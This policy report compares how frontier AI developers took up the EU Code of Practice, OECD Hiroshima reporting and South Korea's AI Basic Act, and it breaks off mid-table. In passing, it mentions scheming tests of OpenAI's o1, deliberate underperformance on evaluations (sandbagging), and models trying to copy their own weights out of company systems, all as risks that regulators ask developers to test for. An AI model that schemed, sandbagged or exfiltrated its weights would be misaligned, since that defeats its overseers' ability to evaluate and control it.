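# Which frontier AI developers accepted the EU Code of Practice, Hiroshima reporting and South Korea's frontier duties, 2025–2026

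## What the three regimes ask, and what counts as accepting them

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Since 2025, governments have asked them to answer for the safety of those models under three regimes. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which companies can sign in full, in part or not at all. The G7 governments have a code of conduct from their 2023 Hiroshima Process, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes companies' reports on how they follow it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, binds companies without requiring a signature.

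Most of the record concerns nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. This report includes Chinese and Korean developers where there is evidence about them. "Accepting" means something different under each regime, since signing, publishing a questionnaire and filing with a ministry commit a company to different things.

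### The EU: binding duties and a voluntary Code

The duties in the AI Act fall on providers of general-purpose models. A provider is a company that develops such a model, or commissions one, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. There are exceptions, such as a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, which is too narrow to qualify.

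*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives every provider four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including the training process and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers. It must tell companies that build on the model enough for them to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting rights holders who have reserved their works. It must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

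Systemic-risk models are the most advanced general-purpose models, and their providers have extra duties. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text, presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities of this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the working threshold for general-purpose models. A provider whose model crosses that line, or foreseeably will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, which the Commission then accepts or rejects. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as systemic-risk.

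Article 55 sets out the extra duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it against theft and misuse. These duties apply even if the model is openly released.

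These are broad duties, and the Code offers specific measures for meeting them. Thirteen independent experts drafted it in a process with over 1,400 participants, and it came out on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) explains that the transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, while the safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with systemic-risk models. A full signatory has signed the whole Code, a partial signatory only some chapters, and a non-signatory none. A refuser is a non-signatory that has publicly declined to sign rather than stayed silent.

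Signing the Code creates no new legal duty. The European Commission states in its questions and answers on the Code that it "does not impose obligations" and serves only to show compliance with existing ones. A company that doesn't sign owes the same documentation and copyright policy as a signatory, and the same risk assessment if its model poses systemic risk. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code, while non-signatories have to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

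Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that takes this second route must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information (formal demands by the AI Office for documents or answers) and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies. Declining the Code is therefore not a breach, but it can take up more of a company's time and require it to disclose more. The guidelines don't specify whether extra requests will follow or how many, so the added burden depends on the AI Office. A partial signatory faces the same burden for each chapter it leaves out.

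Signing the Code does not give a provider a legal presumption that it has met its duties. Once European standards bodies have written harmonised standards for these models, a provider that follows them will have that presumption for the duties they cover. The Commission treats the Code as a temporary tool until then. The European Commission's invitation to sign the GPAI Code of Practice (2025) describes a signature as a signal of intent to adhere, on a form that someone with authority to bind the company must sign. The Commission's *General FAQ* on signing adds that there is no deadline and that a signatory may withdraw at any time.

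The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories with incomplete implementation as acting in good faith and would not reproach them for violating the Act. This protected signatories less than it appears to, because the Commission could not fine any company that year.

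Since August 2026, the maximum fine has been 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for the largest developers because it is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, allows a fine if the provider has intentionally or negligently broken the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, disobeyed a measure the Commission requested, or withheld access to a model. Failure to sign the Code is not a ground for a fine, but a non-signatory that attracts more requests has more occasions on which a poor answer could lead to one. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take Code commitments into account when it sets the amount, whereas the guidelines say only that it may treat them as a mitigating factor. Neither text gives the size of the reduction.

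### Hiroshima: a public report without a check on its substance

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out 11 actions as voluntary guidance. The first asks developers to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. The risks it names include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The second action covers misuse after release, and the third asks for public reports on what each significant new system can and cannot do. The fourth covers sharing information about incidents, and the fifth asks for published risk management policies. The sixth covers security, including the protection of model weights, the learned numbers in a trained model. The remaining five cover marking AI-generated content,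 safety research, work on problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

Much of this overlaps with the AI Act, which also covers testing, incident reports, security and respect for copyright, so a company that complies with Articles 53 and 55 already has much of the material for a Hiroshima report. The G7 text is looser, though, and no authority can enforce it against a company. It sets out what organisations "should" do, often "as appropriate", and invites governments to implement the actions in their own ways.

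During Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. In February 2025 the OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire built around the 11 actions. A company's published answers are its Hiroshima report. The first version of the questionnaire was for developers of advanced AI systems, and version 2.0 is also open to companies that deploy or supply systems others have built.

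To take part, a company must be based in an eligible jurisdiction, answer every question, attest that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD publishes the full submission. Its staff check that the company is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work. They do not assess the substance, as the OECD states in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and being on the public list is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

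The OECD's one sanction is removal from the list, which it may impose when a company misses the yearly report, ignores a request for a further submission, knowingly gives inaccurate information, or acts inconsistently with what it reported. The last ground could in principle hold companies to what they report. But the OECD does not examine the substance of a report when it arrives, so it would probably learn of an inconsistency only from outside. The safest assumption is that a filing proves little more than that a company was willing to describe its practices in public under its own name.

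### South Korea: a statute with nothing to sign

South Korea enacted the AI Basic Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The two provisions that matter most for frontier developers are Article 32, on AI safety, and Article 36, on domestic representatives (English edition, Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026).

The Korean safety duty, in Article 32, is to manage the risks of the most advanced AI systems and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It applies only to systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU presumption, that also meet further conditions. Article 36 requires foreign AI companies above certain levels of revenue or use, if they have no address or office in Korea, to appoint a person or firm there as their representative and notify the ministry. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this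 representative as a liaison with the government in the introduction to its translation of the Act. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the representative also submits the safety results, so a foreign developer that must appoint one and has not done so lacks the proper channel for submitting them.

Companies have no document to sign for South Korea's frontier duties, so their acceptance has to be judged by whether they appoint a representative, submit safety results, or lobby over the rules. Lobbying is the weakest evidence, because a company may push for a narrower duty and still comply, or say nothing in public and do nothing to comply.

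The penalties are small, with fines of up to 30 million won. *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*, from the legal publisher Chambers, lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, failing to designate a required representative, and disobeying a corrective order. Neglecting the safety duty is not itself a ground. On that reading, a developer that submitted no safety results would risk a fine only if it then disobeyed a ministry order to comply. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) describes this sequence for a different group of systems, which the Act calls high-impact because they are used in fields such as health care or hiring.

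Thirty million won is about US$21,000, a negligible sum for a frontier developer. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview. Losing the Korean market for some weeks would cost a large provider far more than the fine. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, reports a grace period of at least one year in which the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations.

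| Regime | Who is covered | Act that shows acceptance | Who checks it | Maximum penalty | Penalties possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for systemic-risk models | Signing the Code, whole or by chapter | AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act; none for declining the Code | 2 August 2026 |
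| Hiroshima reporting | Organisations in eligible jurisdictions that choose to report | Submitting a Hiroshima report | OECD staff, for eligibility, completeness and working links | None; the OECD can remove a company from its list | Never |
| Korean AI Basic Act | Developers of the most advanced AI systems; large foreign AI companies, for the representative | Appointing a representative where the Act requires one; submitting safety results | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won | 22 January 2026 in law; the ministry generally defers fines for at least a year |

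### Grades of acceptance

Five grades describe what a developer did under each regime in a given period.

- Accepted in full: the developer signed all three chapters of the Code, had a complete Hiroshima report published in that round, or took every step that the Korean Act required of it.
- Accepted in part: it signed only some chapters of the Code, or took one of the steps due in Korea without the other. Hiroshima has no such grade, because the OECD requires an answer to every question.
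- Refused: it said publicly that it would not sign, report or comply. Criticism of a rule, or lobbying against it, is not enough.
- No record: no public evidence shows that it accepted or that it refused.
- Not eligible or not covered: the regime was closed to it or did not apply, for example because it had its base outside the jurisdictions from which the OECD takes reports, or because its systems fell below the Korean threshold.

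The grades measure commitment, so a company that signed the full Code may still implement it badly, and one that refused may run better safety tests than the Code requires. Each grade covers a single period. A company that reports to the OECD in one round but not the next is graded as accepting in full for the first round and as having no record for the second.

"No record" needs the most care because silence is easily mistaken for refusal. The Commission names only signatories that agree to be named, and it warns that some may not appear on its list at once. A large developer still missing a year later has most likely not signed, but its absence doesn't show why or how it meets its duties. It may be sending the AI Office a full account of its alternative measures, which the Commission must keep confidential. A company that doesn't submit a Hiroshima report has at most declined an invitation,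 and may never have considered it.

Evidence is even scarcer in Korea, because developers report appointments and safety results to the ministry, and outsiders see only what the ministry or the company discloses. A foreign developer with no known representative may not need one because it already has a Korean office, or it may be using the grace period to prepare. A reported appointment may also have been made under a different law. The Korean news site Digital Today reported that OpenAI had designated a local representative, but OpenAI did so under Korea's privacy law, which has its own requirement. OpenAI said it would also follow the AI Basic Act's rule, but that statement doesn't show that it has appointed a representative under Article 36.

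## The first Hiroshima reports, February to December 2025

### From code of conduct to questionnaire

The G7 adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct in December 2023 and, following the Trento Declaration of March 2024, asked the OECD for a way to monitor it. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The testers included developers of advanced systems, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI. The OECD's *G7 reporting framework* acknowledges that "leading AI developers" also advised on the design, so some of the companies expected to answer the questions probably helped write them.

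By the framework's launch on 7 February 2025, 13 companies had promised to report. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, an entry in a database of policy changes, lists six American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven Japanese ones (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). Meta, xAI, Mistral and Cohere were not among them. The OECD (2025) invited first reports by 15 April and accepted later ones on a rolling basis.

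The first questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. Section 1 covered how a company finds and evaluates risks, and section 2 covered how it reduces them and protects its systems. Each had eight questions. Section 3 covered public documentation, and section 4 covered internal governance and incident handling. The last three sections were shorter and covered labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and work for the public good.

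Some questions were direct, such as "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" in section 2. Others left the company to decide how much to disclose, such as the question in section 1 on how it would "define and/or classify different types of risks related to AI". Another question in section 1 was whether the company used independent outside experts to assess risks and, if so, how. None of the 39 questions required a company to give a test result or state the level of risk at which it would stop developing a model.

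### Who filed and who did not

The OECD lists 14 reports published by 15 April 2025, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which all came out that day. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is dated 18 April. Rakuten's report brought the total to 19 on 23 April, and one from TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, brought it to 20 on 28 May. Four more organisations followed in October and November, including Amazon on 31 October, and the Indian company Infosys filed the 25th report on 29 December.

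These dates explain most of the differences between the official counts. *A milestone in international AI transparency*, the OECD's announcement of the first round, gives a total of 19, including Google. The accompanying list has 20 entries only because Rakuten appears twice. The OECD's September analysis used the 20 reports published by then. The OECD has since written that the first round produced 25 reports and that its 2025 analysis covered them. That total is correct for the whole year, but five of the reports came out after the analysis.

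All 13 companies kept their promise, although Amazon took more than six months longer than the OECD had asked. The delay had no formal consequence, but it left Amazon out of the September analysis.

A company could file in 2025 if it was based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, or that adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of principles from 2019. The United States, France, Canada and South Korea are all OECD members, so Meta, xAI, Mistral and Cohere could have filed, as could large Korean developers such as Naver and LG. The only Korean report of 2025 came from Fayston Preparatory School.

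Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could not take part, because China belongs to neither organisation and does not adhere to the Recommendation. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that the rule also excluded companies from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima Process, including the United Arab Emirates. Their study, for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, is the fullest outside review of the first round, and the page counts below come from its appendix.

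| Developer | Among the 13 that pledged | Report published | Pages | Grade for the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 15 April 2025 | 30 | Accepted in full |
| Anthropic | Yes | 15 April 2025 | 10 | Accepted in full |
| Microsoft | Yes | 15 April 2025 | 60 | Accepted in full |
| Google | Yes | 18 April 2025 | 28 | Accepted in full |
| Amazon | Yes | 31 October 2025 | 23 | Accepted in full |
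| Meta | No | None | – | No record |
| xAI | No | None | – | No record |
| Mistral | No | None | – | No record |
| Cohere | No | None | – | No record |
| Large Korean developers | No | None | – | No record |
| Chinese developers | No | None | – | Not eligible |

It is unclear why the eligible companies did not submit reports. Knowing about the framework was evidently not enough, since Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had sat on the task force that helped develop it submitted one.

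### How four companies answered

The answers about outside experts are worth comparing because outside testing is the closest these reports come to a check on a company's own claims. OpenAI's report, which has the same title as Google's, names several testers, including the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, which are government bodies, and the independent organisations METR and Apollo. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, and METR tested its autonomy and ability to do AI research. OpenAI also says that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, probed its GPT-4o model before launch. An outsider could check much of this by asking the testers.

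Google describes the outside testing of its Gemini 1.5 model but isn't specific about who did it. The groups, which included an unnamed government body, designed their own tests, and some worked on them full-time while others gave one or two days a week. For the severe risks in its Frontier Safety Framework, Google says only that it "may use additional external evaluators" where it needs their expertise. Microsoft writes that qualified outside experts take part in evaluating its most capable models before release "as appropriate", but in that answer it doesn't name them or explain when their involvement would be appropriate. Anthropic answers by referring to a section of the Transparency Hub on its website.

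In reply to this question, none of the four gives a test result or an example of an outside finding that delayed or changed a release. OpenAI refers readers to its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. It includes testers' findings in them "where possible and relevant".

The answers on risk thresholds differ in a similar way. OpenAI sorts models by capability. A model that reaches its "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. Microsoft tracks three dangerous capabilities, namely help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. It promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Google describes Critical Capability Levels and early warning tests designed to raise an alert before a model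 reaches one of them. It leaves its possible responses, such as tighter security and filters against misuse, to a later answer. Anthropic again refers readers to its website.

Most of this is existing policy. OpenAI takes its levels from its Preparedness Framework, Google from its Frontier Safety Framework and Microsoft from its Frontier Governance Framework. Anyone who had read those documents would learn little about thresholds from the Hiroshima reports. The reports are more useful where a company comments on the limits of its own methods. Microsoft, for example, concedes that the science of AI evaluation is immature and that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings. The first answer in its report also contains the same introductory paragraph twice, a sign of how lightly the OECD handled the texts.

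Anthropic's report answers every question, but only about six of its 39 answers contain anything beyond a reference to another page. These include a description of staff training and a mention of an agreement with other developers to share information about threats. This was enough to pass the OECD's check for completeness. The Transparency Hub may well hold more detail than a questionnaire would, but Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, so a reader who followed the links in December might not have found what the company had published in April.

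That also weakens the OECD's power to delist a company for acting inconsistently with its report, because a report that consists largely of links to pages that can change contains few fixed statements to compare with the company's conduct.

Bogen and colleagues list reports of between 9 and 60 pages, the shortest from Data Privacy and AI, a very small German consultancy. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to outside material, and Anthropic was an extreme case. The reviewers suggest that the companies under the most public scrutiny, which are best able to give detail, may give less of it and direct readers to documents they control.

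### What the OECD concluded and what companies gained

On 25 September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito's analysis of the first 20 reports. The paper compares the organisations' accounts of their practices under the questionnaire's seven headings. This method can show which practices companies claim and how common those claims are, but not whether a company carries out a practice or whether the practice works.

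The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that larger technology firms tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole and described more advanced ways of evaluating them. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations disclosed when people were dealing with AI, but few had adopted watermarks or other technical markers for AI-generated content. Companies that sell to consumers often published model documentation, while those that sell to other businesses provided it mainly in contracts. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's earlier account of the first 19 reports, also found inconsistent disclosure about training data.

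Only four of the 20 reports came from the nine main frontier developers. The rest came from telecoms companies, IT firms, consultancies, a school and a few smaller model developers, so readers can infer little about OpenAI or Google from a statement about "most organisations". The OECD (2025) went further than the evidence allows when it announced in a press release that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, because it relied on descriptions that nobody had verified.

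The evidence that filing helped companies organise themselves is somewhat better. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 filers, most of them Japanese companies and four American, and published their findings on the OECD's site as *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, the same main title as the Brookings review. Many interviewees valued the preparation as much as the published report, because it made departments coordinate, agree on terms and settle who was responsible for what. Some companies took part to show governments that they were ready for future regulation, and others to reassure business customers.

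These benefits are real but administrative. Neither the interviews nor the OECD's summary gives an example of a company that tested a model differently, delayed a release or tightened its security because it had to file. Bogen and colleagues asked filers in their survey whether completing the report had encouraged changes to internal policy, but their published findings do not include a count of the replies. All the evidence comes from organisations that chose to file, and some of the companies had publicly promised to do so, which gave them a reason to speak well of the exercise.

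### The objection that nobody can check or compare the answers

Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports available by late November, held interviews and collected 110 survey responses. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations rarely separated what they already did from what they planned to do. They described testing programmes but seldom gave error rates or benchmark results that would show how well the programmes worked. The answers lacked detail partly because many questions asked only whether a company had a practice.

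The reports were hard to compare because the organisations answered on different bases. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users of it.

The reviewers have ties to the companies they assessed. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and co-author Joshua Meltzer had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the review appeared. The review's criticisms are easier to trust than its praise for the framework because they run against those companies' interests. The four reports discussed above also support the criticisms.

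The OECD largely agrees about comparability. At the launch, its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, spoke of "comparable reporting", but seven months later the OECD accepted that "comparability across reports is sometimes limited". It attributed this to a definition of advanced AI broad enough to admit many kinds of organisation. Its proposals, drawn from participants' suggestions, included more structured answers, separate tracks for developers and users, and a shared glossary. A streamlined questionnaire followed in 2026.

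The OECD also reported that participants strongly objected to any ranking of reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part. The concern is reasonable, because a company that admits a weakness could score worse than one that hides it. But the companies raising it are the ones a ranking would expose, and reports can be comparable without being ranked. For example, the OECD could require every developer to name its outside testers and state whether their findings had changed a release.

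It has offered no comparable remedy for the lack of verification. It says each organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its own report, which establishes who is to blame for a false statement but doesn't make one easier to detect. Bogen and colleagues propose, as a modest step, that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor checked, who the auditor was and what it found.

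Even an accurate report would not show why a company had adopted the practices it described. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a commentary for the regulatory news service MLex, noted the emphasis on EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI. Some of the work described in the Hiroshima reports may therefore have been preparation for the AI Act that the companies would have had to do even without the OECD's questionnaire.

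## The developers that signed the whole EU Code, July and August 2025

The EU's Code is more demanding than the OECD's questionnaire because signatories promise to follow set procedures and the AI Office monitors whether they do. Seven of the nine main developers still signed all of it within about three weeks of publication: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

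### From publication to the first list

The Code came out on 10 July 2025, after three drafts and a delay from May, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. Mistral was the first leading developer to agree to sign. OpenAI followed on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its signature conditional on approval of the then-current version by the AI Board, which represents the member states. OpenAI has since described itself as the first US company to sign.

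Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on 18 July that it was "likely we will sign" but that the company still had to read the documents, according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). Anthropic announced on 21 July that it intended to sign, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google announced on 30 July that it would sign, in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*. Microsoft confirmed its signature on 31 July, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

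Developers rushed to sign at the end of July because the European Commission had asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August. There was no deadline, but the Commission wanted the AI Office to know who intended to follow the Code when the legal duties began on 2 August. On 1 August the Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool and published the first signatories (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

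The European Commission listed 26 full signatories, including Amazon and Cohere, and mentioned xAI separately. The list gives names but no reasons. It includes no Chinese or Korean developer, and it has changed slightly since.

The count of 26 signatories overstates how many companies took on new safety work. The safety and security chapter matters only to providers of systemic-risk models, such as OpenAI's o3, an example given in the drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Most of the other signatories are smaller AI firms or business software companies. A company that neither has nor plans a systemic-risk model may still sign the chapter, but the Commission expects it to specify which of its models will follow the measures.

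According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could refuse, but companies were still under some pressure because the Commission had made refusing more laborious.

### What a full signatory takes on

Oliver and Bommasani's transparency chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three measures. According to the law firm AKD, signatories must keep their model documentation up to date, provide relevant information, and protect the quality, integrity and security of that information. The chapter comes with a standard form for the documentation.

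Under the copyright chapter, a signatory adopts and implements a copyright policy. The law firm BCLP lists the measures involved as technical safeguards against infringing outputs, terms of use that ban infringing uses, and a contact point for complaints from rights holders. According to the trade association techUK, the ban goes in the documentation instead for open-source models, and companies may disregard unfounded or repetitive complaints.

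The safety and security chapter is much more demanding. CSET called it the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments that form a cycle. A company completes the cycle before it releases a systemic-risk model and repeats it while the model is on the market.

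The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess and reduce risks. The framework must define levels of risk and describe the safeguards needed at each. It must also estimate when the company will have a model above the highest risk level that any of its models has reached. The company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. It reviews the framework at least once a year, and the review covers any failures to follow it.

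**Risk identification.** Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

It must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could come about.

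**Risk analysis.** For each risk, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in categories such as "moderate". It tests the model with state-of-the-art methods and must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous capabilities as the people who might misuse them. The tests must also reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

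The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. Its risk levels must be measurable and defined by what models can do, and it must leave a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures. If the risks are too high, it promises not to proceed until it has reduced them, which may mean restricting or withdrawing the model.

This is the weakest part of the chapter, because the company both sets the levels and judges whether a model has reached them. The chapter gives no figure for acceptable risk, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both comply with the Code.

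**Mitigations.** Safeguards such as filters, refusals and staged release must withstand attempts to bypass them. The company must also protect the model against theft by insiders and by outside groups without state backing. The chapter describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. "Insiders" includes AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company's systems. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

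By the time it releases the model, the company must send the AI Office a model report that justifies its decision and states what would make that justification fail. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim one first. The company must generally update the reports on its most capable models every six months. It does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve a release.

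Independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, must test the model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal if few organisations have the necessary skills. After release, the company must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It promises not to retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. The Hiroshima questionnaire only asked whether and how a company used outside experts.

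**Incidents.** The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. It is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

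The remaining commitments require the company to make named parts of the organisation responsible for risk, up to board level, and to keep key documentation for at least ten years. The company must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office will therefore know far more than the public about whether a signatory keeps its commitments.

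### What the Commission offered in return

The most concrete benefit of signing was more narrowly focused supervision. In its invitation to sign, the European Commission said that for signatories it would "focus its enforcement on monitoring their adherence to the code", which would give them "greater predictability". They would know in advance which procedures and documents the AI Office would examine. In its questions and answers, the Commission also promised "increased trust from the Commission and other stakeholders", on the grounds that signatories are open about what they do.

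When the Code came out, the European Commission also promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" compared with companies that prove compliance in other ways. Model reports and six-monthly updates are still a lot of paperwork, but a signatory saves effort mainly by not having to design its own method and defend it to the AI Office. For a small company with no systemic-risk model, the standard documentation form may save more effort.

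The European Commission offered signatories "more legal certainty than if they proved compliance through other methods". The law firm Crowell & Moring argued in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) that the Code gives no legal certainty, because following it is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Samwald and colleagues include the same caveat in the text of the Code. The Commission's claim holds up only in relative terms. Signatories can better predict what the AI Office will ask for, but they can't be sure that the Office or a court will find their answers sufficient.

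The promise on fines was vaguer. Bertuzzi reported that signatories were expected to face smaller fines, but neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines sets the size of any reduction. Fines were also a year away, so a reduction can't have been an urgent reason to sign in July 2025.

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version, so a company that signed in 2025 did not agree in advance to a stricter text.

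### Reservations and changes to the drafts

Google expressed the most detailed reservations. It welcomed the final text as closer to Europe's economic goals than the first version, but remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. It objected to departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. It also said AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to the European economy by 2034 if deployed quickly.

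The concern about trade secrets has some basis, because the AI Office receives model reports without commercial redactions. But EU law protects the confidentiality of that information, and companies can remove sensitive commercial details from the summaries they publish. The complaint about approvals is harder to assess, because the safety chapter does not require the AI Office's approval, but testing and outside evaluation could delay a release. Google did not identify the copyright measures it thought went beyond existing law.

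Google still signed up to every measure in the code, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

The other companies' reservations were milder. Microsoft's Nanna-Louise Linde said the AI Act was complex and "would benefit from simplification" (CIO Dive, 2025). Anthropic supported the Code but said its hopes for the EU rules depended on thoughtful implementation, and it stressed that safety standards must stay flexible as methods improve. OpenAI wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups. It also used its announcement to promote data centres, education projects and government partnerships in Europe, which suggests that it signed partly to build good relations with European governments.

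On the day of publication, the technology trade association CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers".

The text had changed considerably by then. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included key performance indicators (KPIs), specific measures of whether a company has kept a commitment. The drafters invited written comments on it by 15 January 2025. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the KPIs and strengthened the reporting commitments. It had 16 commitments for providers of systemic-risk models, while the final version has ten.

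Drafters can merge commitments without removing their content, so the lower number of commitments doesn't prove that the final Code is weaker. Dropping the KPIs probably mattered more. The final text still sets numerical deadlines, but much of it relies on terms such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art", which the AI Office has to interpret case by case. So many people took part in the drafting that it is difficult to trace a particular change to a particular objection.

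### How much was new to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI wrote that signing reinforced safety measures it had already pioneered. Anthropic said the frameworks required by the Code "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published almost two years earlier. The Code does overlap with both companies' existing practice, though each had an interest in presenting it as confirmation of that practice. The table compares the Code with the practices the three companies described in their signing statements and Hiroshima reports.

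| Step in the Code | What the companies already described | What signing commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google's Frontier Safety Framework | An unredacted copy for the AI Office and a yearly review that covers any failure to follow the framework |
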